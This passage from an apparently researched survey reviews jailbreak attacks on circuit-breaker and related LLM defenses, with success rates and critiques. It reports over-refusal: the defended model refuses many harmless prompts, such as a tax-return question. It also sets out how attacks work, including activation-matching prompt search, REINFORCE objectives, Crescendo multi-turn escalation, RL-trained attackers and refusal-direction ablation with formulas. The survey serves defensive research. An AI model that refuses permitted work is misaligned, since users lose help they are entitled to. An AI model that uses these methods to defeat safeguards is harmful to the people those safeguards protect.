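Easley and Farquhar trained their own circuit-breaker models and tested them under the handicapped attack described above. On Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers made almost no difference: the attack succeeded 93.7% of the time, against 95.3% for the ordinary model. On Llama-3.1-8B, they lowered the success rate from 93.8% to 65.6%, while LIRA's strongest version lowered it to 28.1%. Since the unrestricted attack defeats LIRA as well, these figures show how much harder each defense makes the search but don't guarantee that it will stop an attack.

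There is less evidence on LAT, which trains only against perturbations of limited size. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the released RR, LAT and triplet-loss versions of Llama-3-8B along with 18 other open models, searching over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It scored answers with StrongREJECT and rejected settings that lowered a model's score on a knowledge test by more than a tenth. The embedding-space attack raised harmfulness only mildly in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This result is far below 100%, perhaps partly because *TamperBench* chose the best setting for each model as a whole, whereas Schwinn and Geisler chose the best reply to each request. Retraining the weights weakened safety far more, and at least one attack in the suite succeeded against each of the 21 models.

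Combining circuit breaking with LAT brings a modest gain at most. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, compared its method with circuit breaking, both alone and with LAT. It reports that the two versions of circuit breaking performed about equally overall, though the one with LAT tended to resist some attacks through the input better.

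## Text prompts chosen with the help of the model's internal states

Attackers can send a prompt made of real tokens to any copy of the model, including one on a company's servers, which they can't do with optimized input vectors. White-box attackers therefore often use the weights only to search for a prompt. GCG, the standard search of this kind, almost always failed against circuit breakers. Several teams still searched over tokens but changed the objective, and they got harmful answers more often, though far less often than embedding-space attacks did.

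### What goes wrong when an attacker forces an opening

Token forcing optimizes a prompt to make a fixed opening to the model's response likely. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, describe two faults in this objective. Well-trained models such as Llama-2 often write the opening and then refuse, so an attack can fail even when its loss is close to zero. The search also tended to find prompts that stated part of the opening, which the model then repeated. This satisfied the objective but made the model no more likely to continue with the answer.

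The other fault is that the chosen opening may be very unlikely. For one harmful request, Llama-3-8B gave a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to the word of agreement that many attacks force, and 4 × 10⁻⁶ to another word that would have worked just as well. The second word is 500 million times as likely, so an attacker who forces the first makes the search much harder for no benefit.

The research group Confirm Labs tested circuit breakers within days of the release of the models and code. Using a single harmful request, its researchers Thompson and Sklar tried to make the representation rerouting (RR) version of Llama-3 begin its answer with various openings. With the standard opening, 2,675 search steps raised the probability of the first word from about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.0007, which was still far too low. A second opening, whose first word was initially about 100 million times as likely, also failed.

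Thompson later wrote on the forum LessWrong, as tbenthompson, that the fourth opening worked. It contained no words of agreement and went straight to the substance of an answer. Confirm Labs called this a moderate vulnerability. Thompson had seen the same pattern in Llama-2 and Phi-3, the hardest open models the group had attacked, and took it as a sign that defenses do not generalize far beyond their training examples. But Thompson thought circuit breakers generalized better than most defenses.

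### Matching a copy of the model that complies

Confirm Labs then attacked the RR model with a different objective, based on internal activations, and reported that this broke the model easily. The method resembles a common way of training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", except that the attacker changes the prompt instead of the student's weights.

Thompson and Sklar first make the teacher, by fine-tuning a copy of the target model on 2,500 harmful examples until it complies with harmful requests. The teacher receives a plain request and writes the beginning of an answer. The student is the original target model. It reads the same request with attack tokens around it, followed by the teacher's answer. The search looks for attack tokens that bring the student's internal states, as it reads this answer, close to the teacher's. Over the K tokens of the answer, the loss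 is

L = (1/K) · Σ ‖sᵢ − tᵢ‖²

where sᵢ is the student's residual stream at token i and layer 20, and tᵢ is the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher represents the answer's two tokens as (3, 4) and (1, 2), and the student represents them as (3, 1) and (1, 2). The squared distances are 9 and 0, so the loss, their average, is 4.5. If a different attack token moves the student's first vector to (3, 3), the loss falls to 0.5. That token would score better in the search even if the probability of the opening had not changed.

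In this version of the attack, fine-tuning changes only the layers up to the fourth. The later layers are the same in both models, so a state at layer 20 should affect what each model writes next in much the same way. Another version matches the two models' next-token probabilities instead. Both versions still force the first few tokens, but when the attacker clamps the loss, raising a token's probability above 60% no longer reduces the loss, so the search can focus on the tokens that are still unlikely.

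Matching activations is well suited to attacking RR, which Zou and colleagues trained by pushing apart the states at layers 10 and 20. The attacker can measure how far the target's state is from one that supports a harmful answer at one of those layers. Tramèr and colleagues had used a similar approach against image classifiers.

A LessWrong commenter asked why an attacker would bother with the prompt when the teacher already answers harmful requests. Thompson agreed that fine-tuning is enough for someone who only wants harmful text from an open model. Developers, however, can train against such prompts or use them to locate a model's vulnerable parts. The prompt also works on the unmodified target, without any editing of its activations.

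Thompson and Sklar also wanted prompts that read like ordinary text, because a simple filter can catch the nonsense GCG produces. Such filters measure perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 33 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 33 equally likely tokens. Penalizing perplexity alone led to prompts that repeated the same token dozens of times, since repetition is easy to predict, so they averaged the perplexity over several models and added a penalty for repetition. They also let the search insert, delete and swap tokens before and after the request.

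On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the method succeeded against Llama-2-7B 96.0% of the time, with an average prompt perplexity of 33. GCG succeeded 56.0% of the time, with an average perplexity above 100,000. Against the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the method succeeded 93.5% of the time. Each attack took about 15 minutes on one high-end graphics processor and cost less than a dollar. The improvement over GCG cannot be attributed to the new objective alone, because the search method and prompt length also changed. The prompts were also less natural than their perplexity suggests, because these runs left out the repetition penalty and many tokens recurred.

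The researchers also optimized a single prompt for ten requests and three models at once. It succeeded on 88% to 90% of new requests to those three models but only 3% of requests to Llama-3-8B, so a prompt found with one model's weights may work poorly against another.

None of these rates comes from a model with circuit breakers. *FLRT* mentions only that the RR model had not proved robust in initial experiments. The claim that matching activations easily breaks the RR model is therefore much less well supported than the results on ordinary models.

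### What a single broken request can show

A LessWrong commenter criticized the Confirm Labs study for, in effect, tuning the forced opening on one request and then evaluating it on that same request. The method also needs a person or a second model to write a plausible opening each time, and the commenter thought developers could easily train against such openings.

This critic cared about how much extra work a defense creates for the attacker. If breaking an RR model took four times as many GCG runs per success and hand-chosen openings, and the attack still worked only inconsistently, the critic would count that as a very strong result for circuit breakers. The critic also warned about false successes, where a model sounds compliant but cannot supply the detailed knowledge requested.

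tbenthompson replied that a working opening had been very easy to find. Thompson also doubted that training against alternatives would be easy, because there are so many of them and no model had come close to resisting them all. Another participant argued that a single case can be informative about a method meant to provide adversarial robustness, since what counts there is the worst case and not the average. The critic accepted this in part, but maintained that one example could not show how much the attacker's burden had grown.

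The critic was right about what the experiment measured. Zou and colleagues had already reported that some attacks succeeded, so one more broken request doesn't contradict their figures. The worst-case argument would be decisive only against a claim that no attack works. But the experiment reveals a problem with the original GCG result. If changing the opening can decide whether an attack succeeds, a low success rate with the standard opening is weak evidence that attacks with other openings would fail. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need to test many requests, using a search that doesn't depend on a well-chosen opening.

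### Rewarding any harmful answer

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran such a test. Their attack looks for the prompt x that maximizes

E[ R(y) ], with y drawn from P(y | x)

Here y is a whole reply from the model and R is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how harmful the reply is. If the judge is well calibrated, this average equals the probability that the model will give a harmful reply, in any wording.

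The two objectives can favor different prompts. Suppose prompt A gives the chosen opening a probability of 60%, but the model always continues harmlessly. Prompt B gives that opening a probability of 1%, but 30% of the model's replies to it are harmful. Token forcing ranks A higher, while the new objective ranks B higher. Ordinary GCG produced a result like A on Google's Gemma 1.1 model. The probability of the forced opening rose above 60%, but the model then completed its answer harmlessly.

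Maximizing the new objective is harder because the attacker cannot simply read off how each change to the prompt will affect a judge's opinion of text that the model has yet to write. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that dates from 1992, gets around this by sampling replies and scoring them. The search then follows

Σ (Rᵢ − bᵢ) · ∇ log P(yᵢ | x)

where bᵢ is the average score of the other replies in the sample. If three replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.3. The search makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. Some other attacks use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks, but here it only guides the choice of tokens.

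At the start of an attack, a well-defended model may refuse every time, which leaves no harmful reply to learn from. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a seed to the sample of replies, either the usual forced opening or a harmful answer from an earlier attack. The sample also includes a random reply, the model's most likely reply and, once there is one, the most likely harmful reply so far. In one run on the ordinary Llama-3, a random reply was harmful at step 7, and by step 17 the model's most likely reply was harmful too, without the seed ever becoming very likely.

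The researchers ran GCG on 200 HarmBench requests with its default settings, using 500 search steps and a suffix that started at 20 tokens. But they changed the objective and a few details of how the search keeps its best result.

| GCG objective | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 35% | 2% |
| Any harmful answer | 73% | 23% |

The paper's abstract reports a larger increase for circuit breakers, from 2% to 50%. The 50% comes from runs seeded with harmful answers from successful attacks on the ordinary Llama-3. These seeds existed only for requests on which those attacks had succeeded, so the test left out the requests on which the ordinary model was hardest to attack. If the subset was 73% of the 200 requests, 50% of it would be about 37% of the total. The rate over all 200 could be higher, since attacks on some of the omitted requests might also have succeeded.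 The like-for-like change is from 2% to 23%.

Another experiment relevant to the Confirm Labs dispute used AdvPrefix, an automated method that finds openings suited to a particular model. Forcing these openings on the RR model succeeded 14% of the time, while using them as seeds for the new objective succeeded 50% of the time. Choosing a better opening therefore helps against circuit breakers on more than one request, as Thompson had suspected, but much less than giving up the fixed opening.

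The same HarmBench judge guided the search and scored the results, so the attack could have exploited the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues checked random examples and saw no systematic problem, but they also report that the RR model often starts to stutter late in its answers. Simko and colleagues noticed that this judge tends to give too much weight to the opening of a reply, so some of the 23% may be of little use to an attacker. But Geisler and colleagues had a tight computing budget and did not tune the attack to each model, so a longer search might have found more.

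Tests on the ordinary Llama-3 suggest that most of the new objective's benefit comes from using it to choose among candidate replacement tokens, and less from using its gradients to propose them. When the researchers proposed tokens at random but chose among them with the new objective, the attack still did much better than ordinary GCG. Proposing tokens with gradients from the old objective also worked well, as long as the new objective made the choice.

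### Rewording the request

The attacks so far add tokens to a request. LatentBreak instead replaces words in the request with near-synonyms, so that the model represents it more like a harmless one. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, first average a model's representations of 128 harmless prompts to find their center, μ. They then go through the harmful request word by word. For each word, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini suggests up to 20 substitutes, and the attack measures the distance

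d = ‖z(p′) − μ‖

where z(p′) is the target model's representation of the reworded request at a chosen layer. The attack accepts a substitute only if it brings the request closer to the center and GPT-4o-mini judges that the intent is unchanged. After each pass through the request, the target model answers it. The attack stops if a judge marks the answer as harmful, or after 30 passes.

The researchers compared LatentBreak with several other white-box attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. AutoDAN evolves long, hand-written jailbreaks, and SAA combines a long template with an optimized suffix. The table gives success rates in percent.

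| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GCG | 79.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 94.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| SAA | 88.1 | 1.6 | 91.2 | 0.0 |
| LatentBreak | 75.5 | 23.9 | 28.3 | 5.7 |

An attack's success on ordinary models did not reliably predict its success against circuit breakers. SAA succeeded on 91.2% of requests to the ordinary Llama-3 but on none of the requests to the RR version. LatentBreak was the weakest of the four attacks on the ordinary Mistral but by far the strongest on the defended one. A tester who picked the attack with the best record on undefended models would have concluded that RR was almost unbreakable.

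However, these other attacks can perform better than they did here. GCG succeeded on just 1.9% of requests to the ordinary Llama-3, compared with 35% in the tests by Geisler and colleagues. LatentBreak's success rate on the defended Llama-3 is also low in absolute terms, at about nine of 159 requests.

The reworded prompts for the RR models were only 21% to 23% longer than the original requests, and they mostly got past a perplexity filter. Mura and colleagues' filter checks the least predictable run of ten tokens in a prompt and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. It reduced LatentBreak's success rate from 23.9% to 18.2% on Mistral with RR and from 5.7% to 5.0% on Llama-3 with RR. It stopped all of the other attacks' few successes against these two models.

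To test whether internal feedback made the difference, the researchers built a version of the attack that instead chose substitutes by how likely they made the model to begin its reply compliantly. On 50 requests to ordinary Llama-3, this version never succeeded, while LatentBreak succeeded 16% of the time. On ordinary Mistral, this version succeeded 24% of the time and LatentBreak 58%. The comparison did not include the RR models, so it supports using internal states in general but does not measure how much they help against circuit breakers.

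LatentBreak was not tailored to RR, though the researchers did test layers to find the best one for each model. For both RR models this was layer 32, the last layer, rather than one of the middle layers, where RR's training loss applies. LatentBreak uses only the model's representation of the request, so an attack that also tracked the states of the answer might do better.

The results for Llama-3 give a rough answer to the LessWrong critic's question about the attacker's burden. Within the attacks' fixed budgets, RR made the model considerably harder to attack with text. It cut LatentBreak's success rate from 28.3% to 5.7% and the REINFORCE attack's from 73% to 23%. Neither paper reports how much more effort an attacker would need to restore the original success rates.

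### Refusals of harmless requests

Part of this protection may come from the model refusing more readily. Confirm Labs tested the RR model on 200 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of mostly harmless requests that contain words or ideas associated with harm. The ordinary Llama-3 refused 4% of them and the RR version refused 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller increase, but they used real conversations from the WildChat dataset. After a reader asked about the discrepancy, tbenthompson also ran several models on 200 harmless English prompts from WildChat.

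| Model | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 38.5% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2.5% |

On OR-Bench, the RR model refused 77 prompts and the ordinary model refused 8. On WildChat, the RR model refused 18 and the ordinary model refused 11. The WildChat difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, although it agrees with the increase that Zou and colleagues found.

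Thompson read the WildChat prompts that at least one model had refused and concluded that WildChat and OR-Bench measure different things. Most WildChat refusals had little to do with harm. For example, the Claude models declined to write about copyrighted characters, and a request for clarification could count as a refusal. GPT-4o, which graded the replies, also made a fair number of mistakes. WildChat is therefore a reasonable guide to how often an ordinary user would notice a difference, while OR-Bench concentrates on the requests that an overcautious model is most likely to refuse wrongly. A commenter suggested that the gap may also arise because RR's retain set, the text on which training preserves the model's behavior, resembles WildChat more than it does OR-Bench.

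Many of the extra refusals on OR-Bench were polite and fluent, but in other cases, such as a question about filling out a tax return accurately, the model began to answer and then broke down into repetition or stray symbols. Such breakdowns are typical when a circuit breaker activates, so at least some of the errors seem to come from the rerouting and not just from the refusal examples in the training data. Confirm Labs found no prompt that the ordinary model refused and the RR model answered.

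A model can always resist more attacks by refusing more requests. Thompson therefore distinguished where a developer draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests from how hard it is for an attacker to get the model to cross it. Moving the line makes attacks harder without making the model better at recognizing disguised harm. Another commenter saw little wrong with refusing requests that sound suspicious, and for some products that may be a sensible choice. But these refusals complicate the claim that RR greatly improves robustness while barely reducing the model's usefulness. A fairer test would compare the RR model with an ordinary Llama-3 trained to refuse equally often on OR-Bench. Thompson still considered circuit breakers a major step forward, and Confirm Labs presented the over-refusal as a flaw of this particular model that better training might correct.

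### Does the model react to words or to meaning?

Thompson suspected that RR had made Llama-3 more sensitive to particular words. Saying in a request that everything should be legal often triggered a refusal, even when a person with Covid who could barely breathe was asking for help getting treatment. The RR model also refused to respond to someone who only mentioned that a neighbor dealt drugs and liked guns, while the ordinary Llama-3 expressed sympathy.

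A commenter had evidence that the model was doing more than matching a list of English words. The model refused a question that referred to killing someone only by a euphemism, and it refused harmful requests translated into French. The commenter acknowledged that these might be easy cases.

The two sets of examples are compatible if the model reacts to topics. A French translation and a euphemism both change the words but keep the harmful topic. An assurance of legality brings up the topic of crime, even though the person wants to avoid committing one. On this reading, the model detects harmful topics but poorly distinguishes requests for help in causing harm from other texts about it. Thompson similarly remarked that a request need only mention a "toxic" concept to be refused.

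LatentBreak adds evidence that wording matters too. Its substitutions are meant to preserve the meaning of a request, yet they raised the success rate on Mistral with RR from zero to 23.9%. If the model responded only to meaning, rewording should have made no difference. But the result depends on GPT-4o-mini's judgment that the intent had not changed, and a synonym can make a request milder while leaving its general purpose intact. The LessWrong examples are even weaker evidence, since they are only a few prompts that people tried manually. A better test would vary the words, topic and intention separately over many requests, and record where the RR model's activations begin to diverge from the original model's.

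## Attacks that see only the model's replies

People and programs that relied mainly on the model's replies have broken circuit-breaker models more often than the white-box searches for text prompts did, even though seeing only replies seems like a serious disadvantage.

### Rewriting the request

The simplest example is PAIR, which uses a model to rewrite requests and requires no knowledge of how the developers trained the target. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) compared PAIR with GCG on released versions of Llama-3-8B, averaging the verdicts of three automated judges. They also counted how many of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding requests each model answered. The table gives the results in percent.

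| Llama-3-8B model | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 27.7 | 55.1 | 94.8 |
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 3.8 | 32.1 | 95.6 |
| LAT | 8.0 | 34.6 | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 30.6 | 30.0 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 0.6 | 38.8 | 98.4 |

RR prevented 86% of GCG's successes but only 42% of PAIR's. For RepBend the gap is wider, at 98% and 30%. PAIR still broke the LAT model about a third of the time, even though that model refused about four in five of the harmless requests. RR's high score on harmless requests is less impressive than it looks, because its training data included prompts from XSTest, the same collection used to test it.

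These PAIR rates are much higher than those Zou and colleagues measured, which were 18.7% on the undefended model and 7.5% on the RR model. The two evaluations used different judges, so comparisons between models within the table are more reliable than any single figure.

Muhamed and colleagues suggest that GCG works by suppressing the model's refusal direction, whereas PAIR gets around refusal through the meaning of the request. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how the two attacks operate. A GCG suffix leaves the harmful request in place, so the suffix has to stop the model from reacting to it. PAIR changes the request, for example by giving it a new purpose or setting, and the result may closely resemble something an ordinary user would ask.

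Such a request is hard for any defense that uses the model's internal states to separate harmful text from harmless text. An answer written for a different apparent purpose may not produce states close enough to those in RR's training examples, and a rewritten request may fall outside the limited perturbations used in LAT. A developer can extend either defense to cover more cases, but some of the added cases really are harmless.

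Some of PAIR's successes may be less useful to an attacker than they appear. PAIR can rewrite a request into a milder one, and an automated judge may still count the answer as a success. Researchers at Scale AI checked GPT-4o's verdicts on other automated attacks and found that it often counted an attack as successful when the answer covered only part of the request.

### People with half an hour each

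In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, the same researchers, Li, Han and colleagues (2024), replaced the attacking program with experienced red teamers, people who test models by trying to break them. The red teamers used a chat window, where they could hold a conversation of any length and choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies. They could not see token probabilities, edit the model's replies or write the opening of an answer.

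Each of 240 HarmBench requests went to one red teamer for at most 30 minutes. If that person got only a partial answer, a second red teamer tried without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried the request, and another reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then screened the successes that people had approved and rejected about a tenth of them. Li and colleagues therefore consider their success rates conservative.

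For comparison, they ran six automated single-prompt attacks, including PAIR and GCG, and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Llama-3-8B model | Any of six automated attacks | Human red teamers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% (original tests) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

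The automated attacks poorly predicted which model people would find hardest to break. Cygnet resisted automated attacks best, but people broke it more often than they broke RR. LAT and RR scored almost the same in the automated tests but differed by 24 points in the human test.

The red teamers had no access to RR's internals, but they learned a good deal from its replies. Several noticed that the model produced gibberish when certain terms came up, and that they could not recover the conversation afterwards. They restarted, worked out which terms to avoid and found other ways to refer to the same things. When a circuit breaker visibly disrupts the model's replies, an attacker gets feedback on each attempt. The red teamers' comments also support the suspicion that RR reacts partly to particular words. The LAT model did not produce gibberish, but it gave the red teamers similar feedback by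 cutting its answers short and then refusing to continue.

Li and colleagues warn against treating the table as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. Up to three people worked on a request, and they had several turns. The automated attacks had only one turn, though GCG also had access to the weights. The study also left out the ordinary Llama-3, so we can't tell from it how much protection RR or LAT added against people. One red teamer thought the LAT model was only marginally harder to break than the normal one.

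These results do not directly contradict Zou and colleagues, who limited their claim to single-turn conversations. Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests, 92% took more than one turn. However, ordinary chatbot users routinely hold multi-turn conversations, so a defense that covers only the first message leaves out much of normal use.

### Is it the person or the conversation?

The red teamers differed from the automated attacks in both skill and number of turns, so either could explain their success. Cygnet's later record offers an imperfect test of skill alone. In August 2024, Gray Swan AI, which makes Cygnet, announced a public jailbreaking contest, with $40,000 in bounties according to the company's *Latest News*. Croft, a contestant, recalls in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* that the contest covered 25 anonymous models, including three versions of Cygnet,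 and allowed only single prompts with no follow-up.

According to Croft, nobody broke the three Cygnet models in the first 24 hours of Gray Swan's contest. Gray Swan extended the contest to a month, and still nobody broke them. Weeks earlier, Li and colleagues' red teamers had obtained harmful answers from Cygnet on 169 of 240 requests. They got another 17 by continuing the conversation after the circuit breaker had tripped, which was possible through the API but not in the public chat window.

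The simplest explanation for the conflict between the two records is that Cygnet resisted single prompts well but conversations badly. The contest's choice of topics, a handful of very dangerous ones and a few political ones, could also have affected the results, as could an automated filter that removed some replies before Croft could claim them. The Cygnet versions may have differed too, and the contest result is based on one participant's recollection.

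Evidence from the opposite direction comes from an automated version of Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocent questions and moves toward the harmful goal in small steps, each building on the model's previous reply. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) had one language model run the attack and another judge the outcome. They made 20 attempts at each of ten goals, with up to ten turns and ten chances to back up and try a different question.

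Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the ordinary Llama-3 and 54.2% against the RR version. RR prevented about 16% of the successes, compared with about 90% in Zou and colleagues' single-turn tests. Results varied widely by goal. RR cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal, but the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another. Some of this variation is probably chance, because there were so few attempts per goal. The judging model's criteria for success also did not always match the researchers'.

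Crescendo's 54.2% is close to the red teamers' 51.7%, but this may be a coincidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, notes that multi-turn studies use different requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Even so, an automated attack broke RR about half the time once it could hold a conversation. The advantage of extra turns is not limited to circuit breakers. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that moving from one turn to several raised the success rate from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5.

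### What the model's states look like during a gradual conversation

To find out why the circuit breakers failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five Crescendo attacks on the RR model by hand, all of which succeeded. They then fed the harmful final reply from each attack back to the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. Because the reply stayed the same, any change in its activations had to come from the context.

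They needed a way to tell whether those activations looked harmful. For this they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on text from RR's own training data. It learned to distinguish the harmful answers that RR was meant to disrupt from the ordinary text that RR was meant to preserve. On examples it had not seen, it labeled 99.9% of tokens correctly for the RR model and 99.7% for the ordinary one. The measure of interest is then

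H(k) = (reply tokens the probe labels harmful) / (all tokens in the reply)

where k is the number of most recent turns the model can see, counting the final one.

Suppose we run the probe twice on the same 200-token reply. If it labels 150 tokens harmful when the model is given only the last question, H(1) is 75%. If it labels 20 tokens harmful when the model is given all four turns, H(4) is 10%.

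The actual measurements followed this pattern. H tended to fall as the researchers restored more of the conversation, usually with a sharp drop from one turn to two. When they replaced the whole conversation with a blunt statement of the goal, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose considerably in every case. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that each question in a Crescendo attack keeps the model's activations in a region that the model associates with harmless text. By the last turn, the model has enough context to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as benign.

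This weakens Zou and colleagues' premise that the representation of a harmful output does not depend on the attack that produced it. A token's activation depends on everything before it, and here the same harmful words had different activations after different conversations. RR's training examples did not include long, harmless conversations leading up to harmful output.

The researchers ran two further experiments to find out which part of the conversation matters. In one, they pasted the entire exchange into a single prompt, so that the model no longer had any sign that it had written the earlier replies. The probe's results hardly changed and the attack generally still worked, so dividing the text into turns is not essential. A conversation is mainly a convenient way to get the model to write the misleading context, which the attacker would otherwise have to supply. In the other experiment,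 they prevented the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies. This made the activations look more harmful in some conversations but had much less effect in others, where the attacker's questions were probably the main reason the activations looked harmless.

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from five conversations, one kind of attack and one family of models. All five attacks succeeded, so the data don't show whether the activations look different when a circuit breaker stops an attack. The probe was also trained only on single-turn examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond to some other difference between those examples and a long conversation, such as topic or style, rather than to whether the model represents the content as harmful.

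No one intervened on the activations either. A stronger test would push them back toward the harmful region midway through a Crescendo conversation and check whether the circuit breaker activates. Another would add gradually escalating conversations to the training examples. X-Boundary, a defense related to circuit breakers, specifically targets multi-turn attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, tested X-Boundary and another defense of this kind and found that attack success rates remained noticeably above zero on every model.

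### An attacker that learns from its failures

The strongest evidence against Zou and colleagues' claim about single-turn attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They attacked twelve defenses and had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

Nasr and colleagues describe most successful attacks, whether by people or programs, as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores the target's responses, selects the promising prompts and updates how it proposes the next batch. GCG follows this loop and uses gradients to propose prompts. PAIR follows it too, using a language model to write the prompts, but doesn't train that model. Against circuit breakers, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model,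 so that it became better at writing prompts for this defense.

The attacking model, which had no safety training of its own, sends a prompt, sees the reply and a score, and writes a new prompt in light of both. It does this five times in a session, and the best of the five scores counts as the session's result. There are 32 sessions for each harmful request. A method called GRPO then favors sessions that scored above average, much as REINFORCE does with replies, but here the result is a change to the attacking model's own weights. In its standard form, GRPO multiplies the update from a session with score r by

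A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose four sessions score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation about 0.26, so the multiplier is about 1.7 for the last session and about −0.6 for each of the others.

Thirty-two sessions of five tries come to 160 prompts per request. GCG tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimize one short suffix. But the paper gives neither the number of training rounds nor the computing time, so the learned attack could take far more resources than 160 prompts suggests. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and they assume an attacker with ample computing power.

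The 100% success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much harder circuit breakers make an attack. Repetition alone might account for much of it, since 160 tries with a 3% chance each would break 99% of requests if the tries were independent. Training probably helped too. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacker generally started badly and improved greatly within a few rounds, but they show no learning curve for circuit breakers. They checked all the successful attacks by hand, so it is unlikely that the attacker was just fooling the judge.

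This attacker also had two advantages over an ordinary chatbot user, because its score combined the HarmBench judge's verdict with the probability the target model assigned to a chosen harmful text. Calculating that probability requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal. The attacker therefore saw more than the model's replies, although it did not need the weights or activations.

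The other advantage was that the attacking model received the methods section of the paper describing each defense. Nasr and colleagues did not repeat the circuit-breaker test without that section, so how much it helped there is unknown. They did make such a comparison for MELON, a defense against malicious instructions hidden in the documents that an AI agent reads. A different automated attack broke MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

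Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that train on existing attacks, and say that all of these defenses generate adversarial examples for training. That description doesn't fit RR, whose training examples are harmful answers and include no jailbreak prompts. Both Zou and colleagues and Li and colleagues call the method attack-agnostic. The label doesn't change the measured success rate, because the attack ran against the defense itself.

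Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to a familiar problem from image classification, where training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. This explanation needs adjusting for RR, which was trained on a fixed set of harmful answers rather than attacks. Presumably, its training did not generalize from those answers to the internal states behind similar ones. The Crescendo experiments point to the same weakness.

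According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it searches for new attacks while the model trains. LAT does this, but it searches over perturbed activations rather than prompts. LAT was not one of the twelve defenses they tested, so there is no comparable figure for it against a learned attacker. The human red teamers' 75.4% success rate gives little reason to expect LAT to withstand one.

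## Removing the refusal direction from a defended open model

An attacker who has downloaded a model can edit it so that it stops refusing, then make harmful requests in plain words without having to search for a special prompt. The simplest such edit requires no training and only removes one direction from the model's activations.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, depends mainly on a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, they ran harmful and harmless instructions through a model and subtracted one average activation from the other:

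r = mean(h, harmful) − mean(h, harmless)

Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along this direction. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so r̂ is (1, 0). For a request with activation (2, 1), the dot product with r̂ is 2, and subtracting 2 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). The subtraction removes the first number, which triggered refusal in later layers, but keeps the second, which might represent the subject of the request.

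An attacker can remove the refusal direction r̂ while the model runs. Abliteration makes the change permanent by removing r̂ from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 open models with modified safety behavior in public repositories, with tens of millions of downloads.

Setting the component to zero can produce an activation typical of neither harmful nor harmless instructions, such as (0, 1) in the example, where harmless instructions average 1 along r̂. Yu and colleagues saw performance drop in early tests when they zeroed the component, so they set it to its average on harmless instructions instead, which would give (1, 1) in the example. This attack drew harmful answers from the ordinary Llama-3-8B 53.3% of the time and from the released LAT model 45.0% of the time. The rate was 10.4% for their own ReFAT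 model, which was trained to refuse with the direction removed.

Yu and colleagues also linked the refusal direction to prompt-based attacks. They took successful prompts from GCG, PAIR and two other attacks and restored the refusal component to its average value for the original, undisguised requests. Most of the prompts then stopped working.

### What LAT does to the direction

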